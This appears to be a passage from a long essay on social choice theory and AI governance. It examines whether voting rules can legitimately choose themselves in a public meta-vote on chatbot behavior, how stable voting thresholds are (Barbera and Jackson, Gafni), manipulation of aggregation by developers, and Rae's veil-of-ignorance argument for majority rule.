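The proof is sound, but it relies on assumptions that a real meta-vote on AI need not satisfy:

- Voters care only about results. They have no objection to a dictatorship as such, and no attachment to equal treatment.
- They know the results in advance. This is reasonable for one request with published rankings, but much less so for a rule that will process thousands of future requests.
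- The rule has to elect itself against any neutral rival, however absurd.
- It has to do so for every profile, including ones that may never occur.
- It is neutral and always returns exactly one winner, without using a lottery.

*Universally Selection-Closed Families of Social Choice Functions* (Şenocak, 2009), a master's thesis that Koray supervised, contains a good example of an absurd rival. The rule picks one voter's favorite when the number of options is odd and the same voter's least favorite when the number is even. It is essential to the thesis's main proof, but Şenocak accepts that no modern society would think of using it.

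Neutrality is more open to dispute. A two-thirds requirement for changing a constitution is not neutral, since it favors whatever is already in place, and many people think it should. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) drops neutrality for this reason, in a model where voters make yes-or-no decisions. Some rules other than dictatorship then stay in place regardless of what voters expect of future decisions, provided that undecided voters side with the status quo. But the only weighted voting rules that do so are those in which every minimal winning side consists of one or two people. This leaves power shared between two or three people, which is not what supporters of a public vote want.

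### Shorter menus and more orderly opinions

Koray and Slinko think the test is too strong to be useful, because it requires a rule to choose itself even when the alternatives include the "most ridiculous rules that no society will ever contemplate using". A society could reasonably exclude some rules in its constitution. They consider a constitution that allows only Pareto-efficient rules.

This allows one new kind of rule, which Koray and Slinko call a Pareto anti-dictatorship. It first removes any option to which everybody prefers the same alternative, then picks whichever remaining option a designated voter likes least. In the three-voter example, everybody prefers b to c and d, which leaves a, b and e. If voter 1 is the designated voter, the rule picks e, which two of the three voters rank last. Koray and Slinko argue that the rule always gives an efficient result, depends on everybody's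 opinion and gives nobody an unfair advantage. Even if they are right, an AI company would probably find the rule hard to explain to its users.

Their result requires a menu where, for each efficient option, at least one rule picks it. A real ballot would list only a few familiar rules, and the outcome would then depend on how voters rank the options. In *On the stability of a scoring rules set under the IAC hypothesis*, Diss, Louichi and colleagues considered a menu of Borda, plurality and antiplurality (another name for the veto rule), with three options and a very large electorate. They calculated that at least one of the three rules elects itself in 98.17% of cases if all ways of dividing the voters among the six possible rankings are equally likely. The figure rises to 100% if each rule gives one point to every rule a voter ranks joint first and none to the rest. However, in about 52%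 of cases all three rules pick the same option, so the choice between them does not matter.

Their example of a failure has 41 voters. Borda and plurality both pick a, while antiplurality picks c, which 21 of the voters prefer to a. When the same voters choose among the three rules, Borda and plurality both elect antiplurality. Antiplurality does not elect itself, because the 20 voters who prefer a all rank it last, while the other 21 split their last-place rankings between Borda and plurality. Each rule therefore selects a rule other than itself.

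A useful test would have to single out one rule, so a high probability that some rule on the menu elects itself is also not very reassuring. In the essay example, all four rules elected themselves, which left the organizers with no basis for choosing between them.

Hermida-Rivera and Kerman proved that if opinions are limited so that every profile has a Condorcet winner, a Condorcet rule is the only unanimous and neutral rule that treats voters alike and always elects itself. When a rival rule picks a different option, a majority prefers the Condorcet winner, and so a majority prefers the Condorcet rule.

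This is the most promising way around the problem for a practical meta-vote. *BallotRank* found that most real elections have a Condorcet winner. But opinions on contested questions about AI may not fall along a single line the way they do in the essay example, which would make cycles more likely. Without a Condorcet winner, a Condorcet rule needs a fallback method, and it can then reject itself like any other rule.

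A supporter of Borda could also object that the test is rigged in favor of Condorcet rules. It repeatedly becomes a choice between two rules, which neutral rules that treat voters alike will normally settle by majority, and Condorcet rules are designed to win two-way majority votes. The main argument for Borda is that it also counts where people rank the other options, which a two-way vote leaves out. Someone can accept that the result shows majority rule is consistent and still think that 13 last places should count against an option.

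### Letting a family of rules choose among themselves

Perhaps a rule need not elect itself, as long as it elects some acceptable rule. Koray and Şenocak (2024), in *Selection closedness and scoring correspondences*, study families of rules in which each member must elect a member of the same family. For example, a constitution might approve several rules and leave open which is in use.

Şenocak illustrates the idea with four voters and three options. Borda picks option 1, and a Condorcet rule with its own tie-breaker picks option 2. Two voters prefer each result, so a vote between the two rules ends in a tie. Borda's tie-breaker then selects the Condorcet rule, and the Condorcet rule's tie-breaker selects Borda. Neither rule selects itself, but the choice stays within the family. The family fails, however, when the Condorcet rule faces the dictatorship of the one voter who ranks option 3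 first. That vote is also a tie, and the Condorcet rule's tie-breaker selects the dictatorship, which is outside the family.

Koray and Şenocak prove that even under this weaker requirement, a family that leaves out any neutral rule passes only if all its members are dictatorships or anti-dictatorships. The family of all neutral rules also passes, but only because the menu can't contain any rule outside it.

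A still weaker version of the requirement is that, for each rule in the family, it must be possible to add other members of the family to the menu so that the rule and every added member can elect themselves. Many families of points-based rules meet this version if every place on the ballot earns more points than the place below. The Borda family, which consists of versions of Borda that differ only in how they break ties, is one of them, but the Condorcet family fails.

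The three-voter example shows how Borda can choose itself. Borda lost to voter 1's dictatorship 2–1. If we add two more versions of Borda that also pick b, voters 1 and 2 still rank the dictatorship first and can put the original Borda second. Voter 3 ranks the original Borda first, then the two new versions, then the dictatorship. With three points for first place and one fewer for each place below, Borda now beats the dictatorship 7–6, although no voter has changed their mind. The extra versions took up places on voter 3's ballot and pushed the dictatorship further below Borda.

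Koray and Şenocak offer the weaker requirement as a way to compare kinds of rules, and it may be useful for that. It would be a bad way to run a meta-vote, because Borda's supporters could win by filling the menu with near-copies. Organizers who count by Borda therefore have to watch for duplicates too, although here near-copies can help a rule instead of splitting its support.

### Drawing a voter at random

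A lottery can avoid the problem in a different way. In *Self-Equivalent Voting Rules*, Hermida-Rivera (2025) examines whether a rule that may pick an option at random can reproduce itself. One rule that can do so draws a voter at random, each with the same chance, and picks that voter's favorite.

Suppose the same lottery is also the meta-rule, and the menu contains one dictatorship for each voter. If each voter ranks their own dictatorship first, drawing a voter at random and following their ballot gives every dictatorship an equal chance. Each voter is then as likely to decide the original question as if the lottery had been used on it directly.

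Hermida-Rivera proved that only one rule reproduces itself while also treating all voters alike and all options alike, giving no chance to an option that everybody considers worse than a particular alternative, and never lowering an option's chances when it moves up in people's rankings. That rule is a lottery that picks one person at random and follows their first choice. It suits an AI system badly because it ignores everything below first place. In the essay example, the chatbot would have a 6/19 (about 32%) chance of declining, a 26% chance of writing the essay as asked, and a 21% chance of giving each of the other two responses. The lottery is fair in that everybody has an equal chance to decide, but the most likely response is also the one that 13 of the 19 people rank last.

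Hermida-Rivera concludes that a society that wants stability and accepts these principles must either use the lottery or use a different rule to decide whether to change its current one.

### Voting on principle

Most people would not make a neighbor dictator just because the two of them agreed about one chatbot response. Koray and Slinko call this point important and credit it to the economist Nicolas Houy, who assumes that people value rules for their own sake. If voter 2 in the three-voter example objects to dictatorship on principle, Borda wins 2–1, even though voter 2 prefers the dictator's result.

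This makes a meta-vote more attractive, because its supporters want to find out which procedures people consider fair. But it does not solve the problem of the meta-rule, since people can disagree about principles as much as about results. Nineteen people could rank the four rules on principle exactly as in the table above, and then each rule would again elect itself.

Houy, in *A note on the impossibility of a set of constitutions*, proves that no set of different neutral rules is guaranteed to lead a group to a single stable choice. Such a choice is possible under a weaker definition of stability, but the difficulty returns when the group also has to choose the rule for choosing the rule, and so on. Another round of voting helps only if people agree more about the higher-level question than about the lower one.

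The same regress arises when people vote on the properties of rules. Suzuki and colleagues justify Nurmi's two methods of counting such ballots by showing which axioms characterize them. This is a respectable way to defend a method, but it means that people voting on which axioms matter rely on someone else's choice of axioms to count their votes.

Koray and Slinko expect that a combined approach might eventually consider both results and principles. That would probably describe real voters better than either alone. Some of the 19 might accept a response they dislike because they think the rule is fair, while others would support any rule that gave them the answer they wanted.

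### Choosing the meta-rule on other grounds

Supporters of a meta-vote can't defend its meta-rule by pointing out that it elects itself, because no rule that counts every voter equally and always produces one definite answer will do so in every case. Even when a rule does choose itself, that is little reason to use it. A dictatorship always chooses itself, and so does a rule that always gives one person the worst possible result. When the theorists in Normandy used approval voting to choose a voting rule and approval voting won, the result showed that many of them liked it, but not that it was the right way to count their votes.

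Failing the test is not much of an objection to a rule either. Borda elects another rule in the three-voter example because two of the three people want a different result on that occasion. This is a problem if voters can replace the rule whenever it produces a result they dislike, but less of a problem if they choose a rule once and keep it for a while.

The organizers can still reduce the dispute over the meta-rule by ending with a vote between two finalists. With only two options, all four rules amount to majority voting, so people who disagree about the rules can agree on how to count the final. The result still depends on how the finalists are chosen. In the essay example, the Condorcet rule would win any final it reached, but if the finalists were chosen by plurality, they would be plurality and the runoff.

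None of this favors the developer. Even if only dictatorships are consistent, it doesn't follow that the company that builds the system should be the dictator. A dictator in Koray's theorem is a voter whose favorite option wins every time, whatever anybody else wants. A developer that chooses the Borda count and sticks to it has no such power. If the company would prefer its chatbot to decline in the essay example, it will still have to accept an essay with a note on objections, because that option wins when the 19 people's rankings are added up.

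The comparison becomes fairer if the developer picks the rule after seeing the rankings, because the voters' opinions then hardly constrain the developer. That power comes from being free to choose late, which Koray's theorem gives no reason to allow.

A committee of experts that votes on which rule to recommend needs a rule for counting its own votes, and any ordinary rule it uses may select a different rule over itself. A single expert avoids this problem only because there is no disagreement to resolve. Committee members who agree can explain why they prefer a rule, but if they disagree, they need a meta-rule as much as the public does.

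Whoever organizes the choice therefore needs a reason for the meta-rule that comes from outside the vote. In a final vote between two rules, the best reason is probably equality, since a simple majority gives neither rule an advantage. Someone who wants to protect an existing rule could reject that reason, and the two sides would have to argue about it.

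## Whether a chosen rule survives once voters can change it

Suppose a company holds a meta-vote, gives a good reason for how it counts the ballots, and adopts the winning rule. A year later, some of the participants want a different one. If they can call another vote, the rule will last only as long as too few people want to replace it. In a 2004 paper, Barbera and Jackson worked out when a rule would survive such a vote. Their test is weaker than Koray's, which required a rule to pick itself from any menu. A rule passes theirs if no rival gets the votes needed to replace it.

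### Voting on a rule before the decisions arrive

In Barbera and Jackson's model, n people vote yes or no on each proposed change to the status quo. A rule is a number s, and a change goes through if at least s people vote for it. With five people, s = 3 is majority rule and s = 5 is unanimity.

When people vote on the rule, they don't yet know what the decisions will be. Person i knows only the probability p_i that they will favor a change when it comes up, and one person's view is independent of another's. A decision is worth 1 to people who get their way and 0 to everybody else, so the value of a rule to person i is their chance of getting their way:

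U_i(s) = p_i × P(at least s − 1 of the others favor the change) + (1 − p_i) × P(at most s − 1 of the others favor it)

The first half of the formula applies when the person favors the change and needs s − 1 others to support it. The second half applies when the person opposes the change and needs fewer than s people to support it.

A rule s, which requires s votes to pass a proposal, is self-stable if, for every other rule s′, fewer than s people strictly prefer s′. No other rule can then win a vote held under s.

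The uncertainty matters because if everybody already knew which side they were on, and the rule required at least a majority, a vote to change the rule would always fail. Only the losing side would want a different rule, and it would always have fewer than the s votes needed to change it.

### A majority that outvotes itself

Suppose five people vote on proposals to loosen a chatbot's restrictions. Three are permissive, and each favors any given proposal with probability 0.9. The other two are cautious, and each favors it with probability 0.1. The formula gives each person's chance of getting their way.

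| Votes needed (s) | Each permissive member | Each cautious member | Who can replace the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.1% | 10.1% | All five prefer s = 2 |
| 2 | 90.8% | 12.3% | The two cautious members, who prefer s = 4 |
| 3 | 84.4% | 32.0% | The three permissive members, who prefer s = 2 |
| 4 | 23.9% | 91.0% | Nobody |
| 5 | 10.7% | 90.7% | All five prefer s = 4 |

Under majority rule, the permissive members already get their way 84% of the time. They would do a little better if two votes were enough. When a proposal has exactly two supporters, both are probably permissive, so each permissive member has about a 66% chance of supporting it. The permissive members have the three votes needed to change the rule, so they lower the requirement to two.

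This is a mistake, because two votes are now also enough to change the rule. The cautious members raise the requirement to four, and the permissive members can't lower it again with only three votes. Their chance of getting their way has fallen from 84% to 24%.

The group as a whole is also worse off under s = 4, the only self-stable rule, than under majority rule. Majority rule gives the five members the highest total satisfaction of any rule in the table, and s = 4 gives the second lowest. Majority rule maximizes the total in every group that fits the model because it always gives the larger number of people what they want, but a group may still abandon it.

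The group got into trouble because it required the same number of votes to pass ordinary proposals and to change the rule. If ordinary proposals still take three votes but changing the rule takes four, majority rule survives, because three people want to lower the requirement, two want to raise it, and neither side has four votes. Barbera and Jackson call using the same rule for both kinds of decision "dangerously simplistic."

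### The theorems and their conditions

The conditions on Barbera and Jackson's results are easy to lose. Gafni, for instance, summarizes their first theorem as showing that simple majority is the only stable rule when a rule governs its own replacement. The theorem assumes that all voters are equally likely to favor change, and the five chatbot voters show what can happen when they are not. Barbera and Jackson proved the following:

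- **Equal probabilities.** If every p_i is the same, majority rule is the only self-stable rule when n is odd. When n is even there are two, n/2 + 1 and n/2.
- **Unequal probabilities.** Take the median of the voters' favorite rules. If it requires at least a majority, it is self-stable. If the voters have only two different probabilities between them, at least one self-stable rule exists. If every voter with probability p has a counterpart with probability 1 − p, majority rule is self-stable.
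- **Mirror images.** If a group has no self-stable rule, the group in which each p_i becomes 1 − p_i does have one.
- **No rules below a majority.** If the menu excludes them, the median of the voters' favorites among the remaining rules is self-stable.
- **A separate amendment rule.** In any group, majority rule is stable if changing it takes unanimity. The median favorite is stable if changing it takes any fixed number of votes from a majority upward. When n is odd, n − 1 votes are also always enough to protect majority rule. Any other combination fails in some group.

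Under the first result, even five people who each oppose 99% of changes would not want a high barrier. Each of them is more likely to be on the larger side than the smaller one, so each wants the larger side to win. The barrier a voter wants depends on how often they oppose changes compared with the other voters.

Some groups have no self-stable rule. In Barbera and Jackson's example, three of five voters have a probability of 1/2, one has 3/8 and one has 3/16. When the rule requires three votes, the first three voters lower it to two, and the other two then raise it back to three, so the cycle repeats. But by the formula, the first three voters gain only 0.2 percentage points each time they lower the requirement, and people would probably not organize a vote for so little. The model leaves out the effort of changing a rule, so it probably exaggerates this kind of instability.

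Given the result about excluding rules below a majority, the chatbot group has a simple remedy, which is to bar proposals for s = 1 or s = 2. The permissive members then like majority rule best of the remaining rules and have no reason to replace it. The exclusion also prevents a separate problem. If two votes out of five can pass a change, two can also reverse it, and the group could go back and forth forever.

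Many constitutions use majority rule for ordinary laws and require two thirds for amendments, which is less than the theorem on amendment rules requires. Barbera and Jackson therefore give a further condition for groups with an even number of voters. It uses each voter's odds of favoring change, z_i = p_i / (1 − p_i), and counts the voters whose odds are at least as high as a certain weighted average of everybody else's. Majority rule is stable under an amendment threshold of S votes if that count is more than n − S and less than S. With a two-thirds threshold, the condition holds when between a third and two thirds of the voters have odds at least that high.

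The condition fails when opinion is lopsided. Suppose 11 of 16 voters each favor change with probability 0.99 and the other five with probability 0.01. The 11 want a threshold below a majority, and they have just enough votes to reach two thirds. A developer who copied the familiar two-thirds clause could therefore still see a large, like-minded bloc remove majority rule.

### California's school bonds

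Barbera and Jackson's real case comes from California, where school districts needed two thirds of local voters to approve a bond, but a statewide ballot measure could change that requirement by a simple majority. In March 2000, *California Proposition 26* (2000) would have lowered the threshold for school bonds to a simple majority, but it failed with 48.7% of the vote. In November, *California Proposition 39* (2000) proposed 55% instead and passed with 53.4%, a share too small to pass a bond under either the old requirement or the new one.

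Barbera and Jackson describe a two-thirds rule that half the voters can amend as "inherently unstable". They prove something weaker, because such a rule survives if two thirds is the median favorite. In their model, people like a threshold less the further it is from their favorite in either direction. The two votes fit that pattern, since someone who favored a threshold of around 55% or 60% could reasonably reject the first measure and accept the second. But about three million more people voted in November than in March, so the different results may be due more to who voted than to people changing their minds. The model also has the same group voting on everything, whereas local voters decide on bonds and the whole state decided on the threshold.

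Californians were still voting on vote thresholds in 2026. Proposition 43 would have raised the vote needed to pass a citizen-proposed local special tax from a majority to two thirds (California Secretary of State, *Limits Voters' Ability to Raise Revenues for Local Government Services*, 2026). Voters rejected it in November (Yu, *Voters reject initiative to make it harder to raise local taxes*, 2026).

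California voters did not get to vote on a related proposal, which would have required any citizens' constitutional initiative that raises a voting threshold to meet that higher threshold itself, according to Ballotpedia's *California Vote Requirements for Initiatives Requiring Supermajority Votes Amendment (2026)*. Legislative leaders agreed to withdraw it in the same deal that put Proposition 43 on the ballot, according to CalMatters' *Real estate tax-cut proposal pulled from ballot in last-minute deal* (2026). Ballotpedia notes that Oregon has had a similar requirement since 1998.

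Such a requirement stops a narrow majority from constraining later majorities. It would be worth having in any process where the public can revise a rule for AI. But it applies only to measures that raise a threshold, so it would not have stopped Proposition 39, which lowered one.

### When some votes can count for more

Barbera and Jackson consider only rules that count everybody equally. In his December 2025 paper, Gafni lets voters replace such a rule with one that counts people unequally. His central theorem covers simple games, the game theory term for rules under which extra support never defeats a proposal, unanimous support passes it, and unanimous opposition blocks it.

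The theorem assumes that everybody expects each voter to favor a future proposal with probability 1/2, independently of the others. It also uses worst-case tie-breaking, which means that a rule has to survive no matter how people vote when they are indifferent between two rules. Under these assumptions, Gafni proves that only dictatorships maintain themselves.

For example, five voters who are each equally likely to support or oppose a proposal might start with majority rule, under which each gets their way 69% of the time.

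1. Three of them propose that only their own votes should count, with a majority of the three deciding. Each of the three would then get their way 75% of the time, and three votes are enough to pass the proposal.
2. Somebody proposes that either of two named members should be able to pass a change alone. Those two would still get their way 75% of the time, so they are indifferent. If both happen to vote for the proposal, it passes.
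3. Either of the two can now pass anything, including a rule that makes them dictator.

Barbera and Jackson found that majority rule is uniquely self-stable when probabilities are equal. That result depends on voters choosing only among rules that give everyone an equal vote. Once voters can exclude each other, three of the five have a straightforward reason to do so, and this first step doesn't depend on ties.

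The second step depends on how indifferent voters vote. If they always keep the current rule, power stays with the three. Gafni also varies what voters expect of future proposals, and the results for simple games depend heavily on both assumptions.

| A rule must survive under | Indifferent voters may vote either way | Indifferent voters keep the current rule |
|---|---|---|
| At least one shared expectation | Every rule under which two opposing sides can't both pass proposals | Every rule |
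| Independent, evenly split votes | Dictatorship | At least the rules in the cell below |
| Every possible shared expectation | None | Dictatorship; a majority of three fixed people; one person with a veto who needs one partner from a fixed list |

Almost any sensible rule can last in a group whose expectations happen to suit it, so it would be wrong to cite Gafni for the claim that every voting system ends in dictatorship. Which rules survive also depends on which ones voters may choose from. Suppose they may choose only among weighted voting rules, in which each person has a fixed weight and a proposal needs more than a set total. Then one more rule survives under independent, evenly split votes and worst-case tie-breaking. This rule gives one person a veto, but that person needs the support of any one other voter to pass a proposal. It survives because the restriction excludes the rules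 that would have defeated it.

People may also have a reason to keep others in the electorate. In an extension of the model, Gafni assumes voters care partly about their own share of power and partly about reaching correct decisions, which larger groups do more often. When each person judges correctly 60% of the time and private gain makes up 60% of what they care about, a committee of 217 people can be stable, but so can a dictator or a very small group. Which of these emerges depends on how many people hold power at the start. When private gain makes up 90%, the large committee is no longer stable. Gafni adds that if AI improves people's individual judgment, the stable group could become much smaller, because consulting many people would help less.

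### Voters who look ahead

The three permissive members of the chatbot panel erred because they considered only the next step. If they had foreseen that a two-vote rule would soon become a four-vote rule, they would have kept majority rule and their 84%, and majority rule would have survived without special protection.

In Gafni's formal version of this idea, a group of voters who could change the rule may decide not to if the change could lead to a later rule they like less than the current one. Gafni tested this by computer on all weighted voting rules for three, four and five voters (11, 80 and 1,683 rules, respectively), with evenly split preferences. With four or five voters, some rules were stable only when voters looked ahead. Some of these were better than the rules that survive without foresight, as judged by a measure that multiplies people's satisfaction together and so favors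 an even spread. With five voters, some were also better in total satisfaction.

Gafni has no general result for larger groups. Working out where a rule change will eventually lead is also much harder for a thousand strangers than for five colleagues, so a public process should probably not rely on voters to do it.

### A harder rule for changing the rule

A separate amendment rule requires less of voters, who don't have to predict anything and only have to accept that replacing a rule takes more votes than an ordinary decision. This makes it the obvious way to protect the result of a meta-vote, and Gafni's results on two-level systems give it some support. He finds that if changing the rule takes unanimity and indifferent voters keep the current rule, simple majority among an odd number of voters survives whatever expectations the voters share.

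Some rules would be changed even if changing them required a unanimous vote. Suppose nine people, in three blocks of three, need seven votes to pass anything. They expect each proposal to please two blocks and displease the third, with each block equally likely to be the displeased one. Every proposal then gets six votes and fails. Each person favors two thirds of the proposals but gets the outcome they want only a third of the time, so all nine would vote for a lower threshold. An AI panel that set a very high threshold for ordinary decisions could face much the same problem.

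Gafni doubts that separate amendment rules work well in practice. People who control budgets, appointments and emergency powers under the ordinary rule can often make the amendment rule ineffective. A developer could do this without meaning any harm. If replacing the Borda count takes a large public majority but the company can still rewrite the questions, change who is sampled or upgrade the model that sorts the answers, it can alter the results without changing the formula. The amendment rule would have to cover those decisions too.

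A high amendment threshold protects whichever rule came first, whether or not it was a good choice. In the chatbot panel, if changing the rule takes four votes, then s = 2, s = 3 and s = 4 are all stable. A panel that starts with majority rule keeps it, but a panel that starts with s = 4 also keeps its rule, even though three of its five members get their way less than a quarter of the time.

This is a bigger problem for AI than for an established state. Few people have experience with how a rule for combining public input works in practice, so the first choice has a fair chance of being wrong. Barbera and Jackson expect a self-stable arrangement to last only while a society's opinions stay roughly the same, and opinions about what a chatbot should do may change quickly because they depend on what chatbots can do.

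If the amendment rule is too strict, people may bypass it. Gafni cites the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States. Amending them required the agreement of all 13 states, but the Constitution that replaced them needed only nine states to ratify it.

### From yes-or-no votes to rankings

The rules in these models decide whether a single proposal passes. A rule for training a chatbot may have to rank many possible answers, and much of the theory doesn't apply to that task. Thresholds can be ordered from one vote to unanimity, and Barbera and Jackson's results about the median depend on voters liking a threshold less the further it is from their favorite. Borda, plurality and the Condorcet rules have no natural order, so there may be no median to choose. Gafni leaves decisions with more than two options for future work.

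The amendment threshold does carry over, because a proposal to replace the current rule with a particular rival is decided by a yes-or-no vote. To see the threshold's effect, suppose the 19 voters in the essay example judge the four rules by the response each one gives, and any rival on the menu can challenge the current rule.

| Votes needed to replace the rule | Rules that nobody can replace |
|---|---|
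| 10 (a simple majority) | Condorcet |
| 11 to 13 | Condorcet, Borda |
| 14 | Condorcet, Borda, plurality |
| 15 or more | All four |

With a threshold of two thirds, or 13 votes, the voters can get rid of plurality and the runoff, but they can't use a 10–9 majority to switch from Borda to a Condorcet rule. That seems a reasonable balance. With a threshold of 15, they are stuck with whichever rule they started with. If that was plurality, the chatbot keeps declining to write the essay, even though 13 of the 19 people rank that response last.

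A high enough threshold still has the general advantage of preventing the rules from replacing each other in a circle. With four rules on the menu, it has to be more than three quarters of the votes. If every replacement in a circle had that much support, at least one person would have to support all of them, preferring each rule to the one before it all the way back to the start, which is impossible for anyone with consistent preferences. With more rules on the menu, the required threshold gets closer to unanimity, which is another reason to keep the menu short.

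The timing of a revision vote also matters more with rankings. In the yes-or-no model, people who already know their side can't change the outcome by changing the rule, provided the rule requires at least a majority. This protection disappears when there are more options. If a simple majority can replace the Borda count after seeing its result, the 10 voters who prefer the survey of both sides can get it by switching to a Condorcet rule. So a change to the rule, whether by public vote or by the developer, should affect only later rounds of input.

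## Who gains from choosing the rule

The 10 voters who could replace the Borda count after seeing its result could choose a Condorcet rule just because they prefer the survey of both sides, even if they don't think the rule is fairer. Developers and experts can also gain more from some rules than from others, so letting them choose doesn't remove the problem. The main remedy that economists and philosophers have proposed is to choose the rule before anyone knows whom it will favor.

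### What each chooser stands to gain

A developer that has seen the public's answers can pick whichever rule gives the response it wants. It can also benefit from the choice of rule without caring about any particular answer. If the public needs very broad agreement to change the developer's guidelines, most proposals on contested questions will fail and the developer's own text will stay in force. A high threshold also protects minorities, so the developer can defend it on principle whatever its real reason.

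Designers may choose a rule because it serves their own interests. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, describes this as choosing "an ethically defensible option for an ethically indefensible reason". The finished process looks the same whatever the designers' motive. Baum expects a system built to maximize shareholder value to be heavily biased, but doesn't assume that governments would do better, since some of them run unfair elections.

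If a large AI company adopts a rule, the experts who invented it gain standing and perhaps paid work. Ge and colleagues, Berker and colleagues, and Baharav and colleagues all propose methods they designed. Researchers naturally develop methods they believe in, so this is no sign of bad faith, but a company shouldn't treat their advice as disinterested.

A developer can also exploit disagreement among experts. A developer that wanted range voting could hire Laslier, who likes that rule best, and one that wanted to avoid it could hire Felsenthal, who likes it least. Either man would give his honest opinion, and the developer would get the result it wanted.

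A majority can gain from keeping ordinary averaging. Suppose 60% of voters disagree with the other 40% on every question. If the angular mean, which gives minorities a proportional share, replaced averaging, the larger group would lose two fifths of the decisions it now wins. The angular mean could win a simple majority vote between the two methods only if some of the larger group voted to accept that loss. The smaller group may also prefer an unfair rule. If it likes the current guidelines, it will want a threshold high enough to let it block any change.

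### Tilting the process before anyone votes

Whoever runs the process may not need a favorable rule to get the result they want. Baum defines manipulation broadly, as any action that changes society's combined values in a way that suits the person taking it. Designers can count only people who are likely to agree with them, write a questionnaire with loaded phrases, or leave out answers they don't want. They can also do something like gerrymandering, which means drawing voting districts to help one side.

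Organizers could manipulate the consensus measure that Anthropic used much as politicians gerrymander districts. The measure multiplies the levels of agreement in two groups. Suppose 90 of 100 people support a statement. If the organizers divide them so that each group has 90% support, the statement scores 0.81 and passes the project's threshold of 0.723. If they put the 10 opponents in a group of their own, it scores zero. Anthropic formed the groups with Polis's standard method, which left less room for manipulation, but an organizer who tried several methods could pick the one that gave the result they wanted.

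Outsiders can interfere once the process is running. Baum's examples from elections include telling opponents the wrong day to vote, refusing employees time off to do so, and using violence, as the Ku Klux Klan and others did to keep Black Americans from voting. If AI systems ever count as members of society, somebody could also create millions of like-minded voters by copying software.

Some influence on people's values is welcome. Teaching ethics changes what students believe, and public debate is supposed to change minds. Baum concludes that designers need a separate standard for telling good influence from bad, and that they can't take it from the public's combined values, because the standard affects those values. An election commission needs the same kind of standard when it allows campaigning but bans bribery.

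### How politicians and voters choose electoral systems

Political scientists have studied self-interest in the choice of voting rules for decades. In *Setting the Rules of the Game* (1999), Carles Boix argued that established parties adopted proportional representation when strong socialist parties threatened them and no single older party could unite the opposition to the socialists. Where one older party dominated or the newcomers were weak, the existing rules usually survived. Kenneth Benoit's *Models of Electoral System Change* (2004) predicts that a voting rule will change when the parties with the power to change it each expect to gain seats. Josep Colomer, in *It's Parties That Choose Electoral Systems* (2005), found that countries tended to have several competing parties before they adopted proportional representation, so party systems shaped voting rules as well as being shaped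 by them.

*Electoral Rules and Minority Representation in U.S. Cities* (Trebbi, Aghion and Alesina, 2008) examines how majorities choose electoral rules. A city can elect its whole council in one citywide vote or elect each member from a separate district. If a minority is fairly small, a united majority can win every seat in a citywide vote. If the minority is close to half the population, the majority risks losing every seat in a citywide vote and is safer with districts that confine the minority to a few seats. The changes that American cities made to their rules between 1930 and 2000 fit this pattern. It is hard to explain why majorities would prefer districts in some cities and citywide elections in others if they were choosing the system they believed was fairer.

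Legislators also choose procedures for individual decisions, often when they already know which outcome they want. Robert Michel, a former Republican leader in the US House of Representatives, said, "Who rules House procedures rules the House."

Ordinary voters have less to gain from the choice of voting rule than politicians do, but they can follow politicians who stand to gain. In a May 2011 referendum, for example, the United Kingdom rejected the alternative vote, the British name for instant runoff. The Liberal Democrats, who had won 23% of the vote but fewer than 9% of the seats at the previous election, campaigned for the change. The Conservatives, their partners in government, campaigned against it, and Labour was divided.

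*Britain Says NO* used a survey conducted with the British Election Study to test four explanations of how people voted in Britain's referendum on the alternative vote (AV). All four helped explain the vote, but people's views of the costs and benefits of reform had particularly strong effects. Voters also tended to side with the party leaders they trusted. *Leader Heuristics, Political Knowledge and Voting in Britain's AV Referendum* (2012) examined the influence of leaders' images and notes that earlier studies had found significant effects of leaders' images in other major referendums.

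Self-interest and loyalty are hard to separate in these results. A Liberal Democrat who voted for the change might have wanted more seats for the party, trusted its leader or thought the new system was fairer. Similarly, if a well-known politician or technology executive endorses the Borda count in a meta-vote on AI, many people will probably judge it by who supports it.

Political parties do not always put their own interests first when electoral rules are being chosen. New Zealand's National Party kept its promise to hold a referendum on an electoral system it did not favor.

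### Rae's argument for choosing early

People can't pick a rule for selfish reasons if they don't know which rule will help them. The philosopher John Rawls called this condition a veil of ignorance, and used it to ask what principles people would choose for a society if they didn't know their own place in it. In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae applied similar reasoning to voting thresholds.

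Suppose five people will vote on proposals that nobody has seen yet. Each person is equally likely to favor or oppose any proposal, independently of the others. Under majority rule, a person gets their way if at least two of the other four agree with them. That happens in 11 of the 16 equally likely combinations of the others' views, a probability of 0.6875.

If a change needs unanimity, a person who opposes it always gets their way, but a person who favors it needs all four others to favor it too, which has a probability of 1/16. Averaging the two cases gives each person a 0.53125 probability of getting their way. So everyone has a selfish reason to choose majority rule.

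The table adds the position of a developer that wrote the current guidelines, has no vote and never wants a change.

| Votes needed for a change | Each voter gets their way | The developer gets its way |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68.75% | 50% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 81.25% |
| 5 | 53.125% | 96.875% |

Choosing the rule early removes a person's bias only if they don't know which side they will usually be on. The voters don't know, but this developer knows it will prefer the status quo whatever the proposals turn out to be, so it gains from the rule that is worst for the voters.

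Rae's argument also assumes that everybody has equally much at stake. Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, explain how the best threshold changes when they don't. For n voters, it is

n × L / (L + G), rounded up to a whole number,

where G is the average gain of those who benefit from a change and L is the average loss of those it harms. With equal gains and losses and five voters, this gives three votes, which is majority rule. But suppose each person has a two-thirds chance of gaining €2 and a one-third chance of losing €5. The formula gives four votes, because two people losing €5 outweigh three gaining €2. If everybody votes for their own interest, the group can expect a total of about €2.30 per proposal with a threshold of four and only €0.99 under majority rule.

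A person behind the veil should therefore want more than majority rule when a change could badly hurt a few people. In the college-admissions example, someone who didn't know whether they would be rich or poor would hardly let a mild dislike of reading about Pell Grants outweigh a poorer student's need for that information.

### Choosing a rule with and without a veil

Real people might not behave as these calculations suggest. In *Tailored Bayesian Mechanisms*, Engelmann and Grüner (2017) tested what people do when they already know their stake. Groups of five chose between a status quo worth nothing to anyone and a change that would give each person a gain or a loss. Participants learned their own amount, proposed how many votes the change should need, and then voted. A computer selected one of the five proposed thresholds. A participant whose proposal was selected could pass the change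 alone if they had proposed one vote, or block it alone if they had proposed five.

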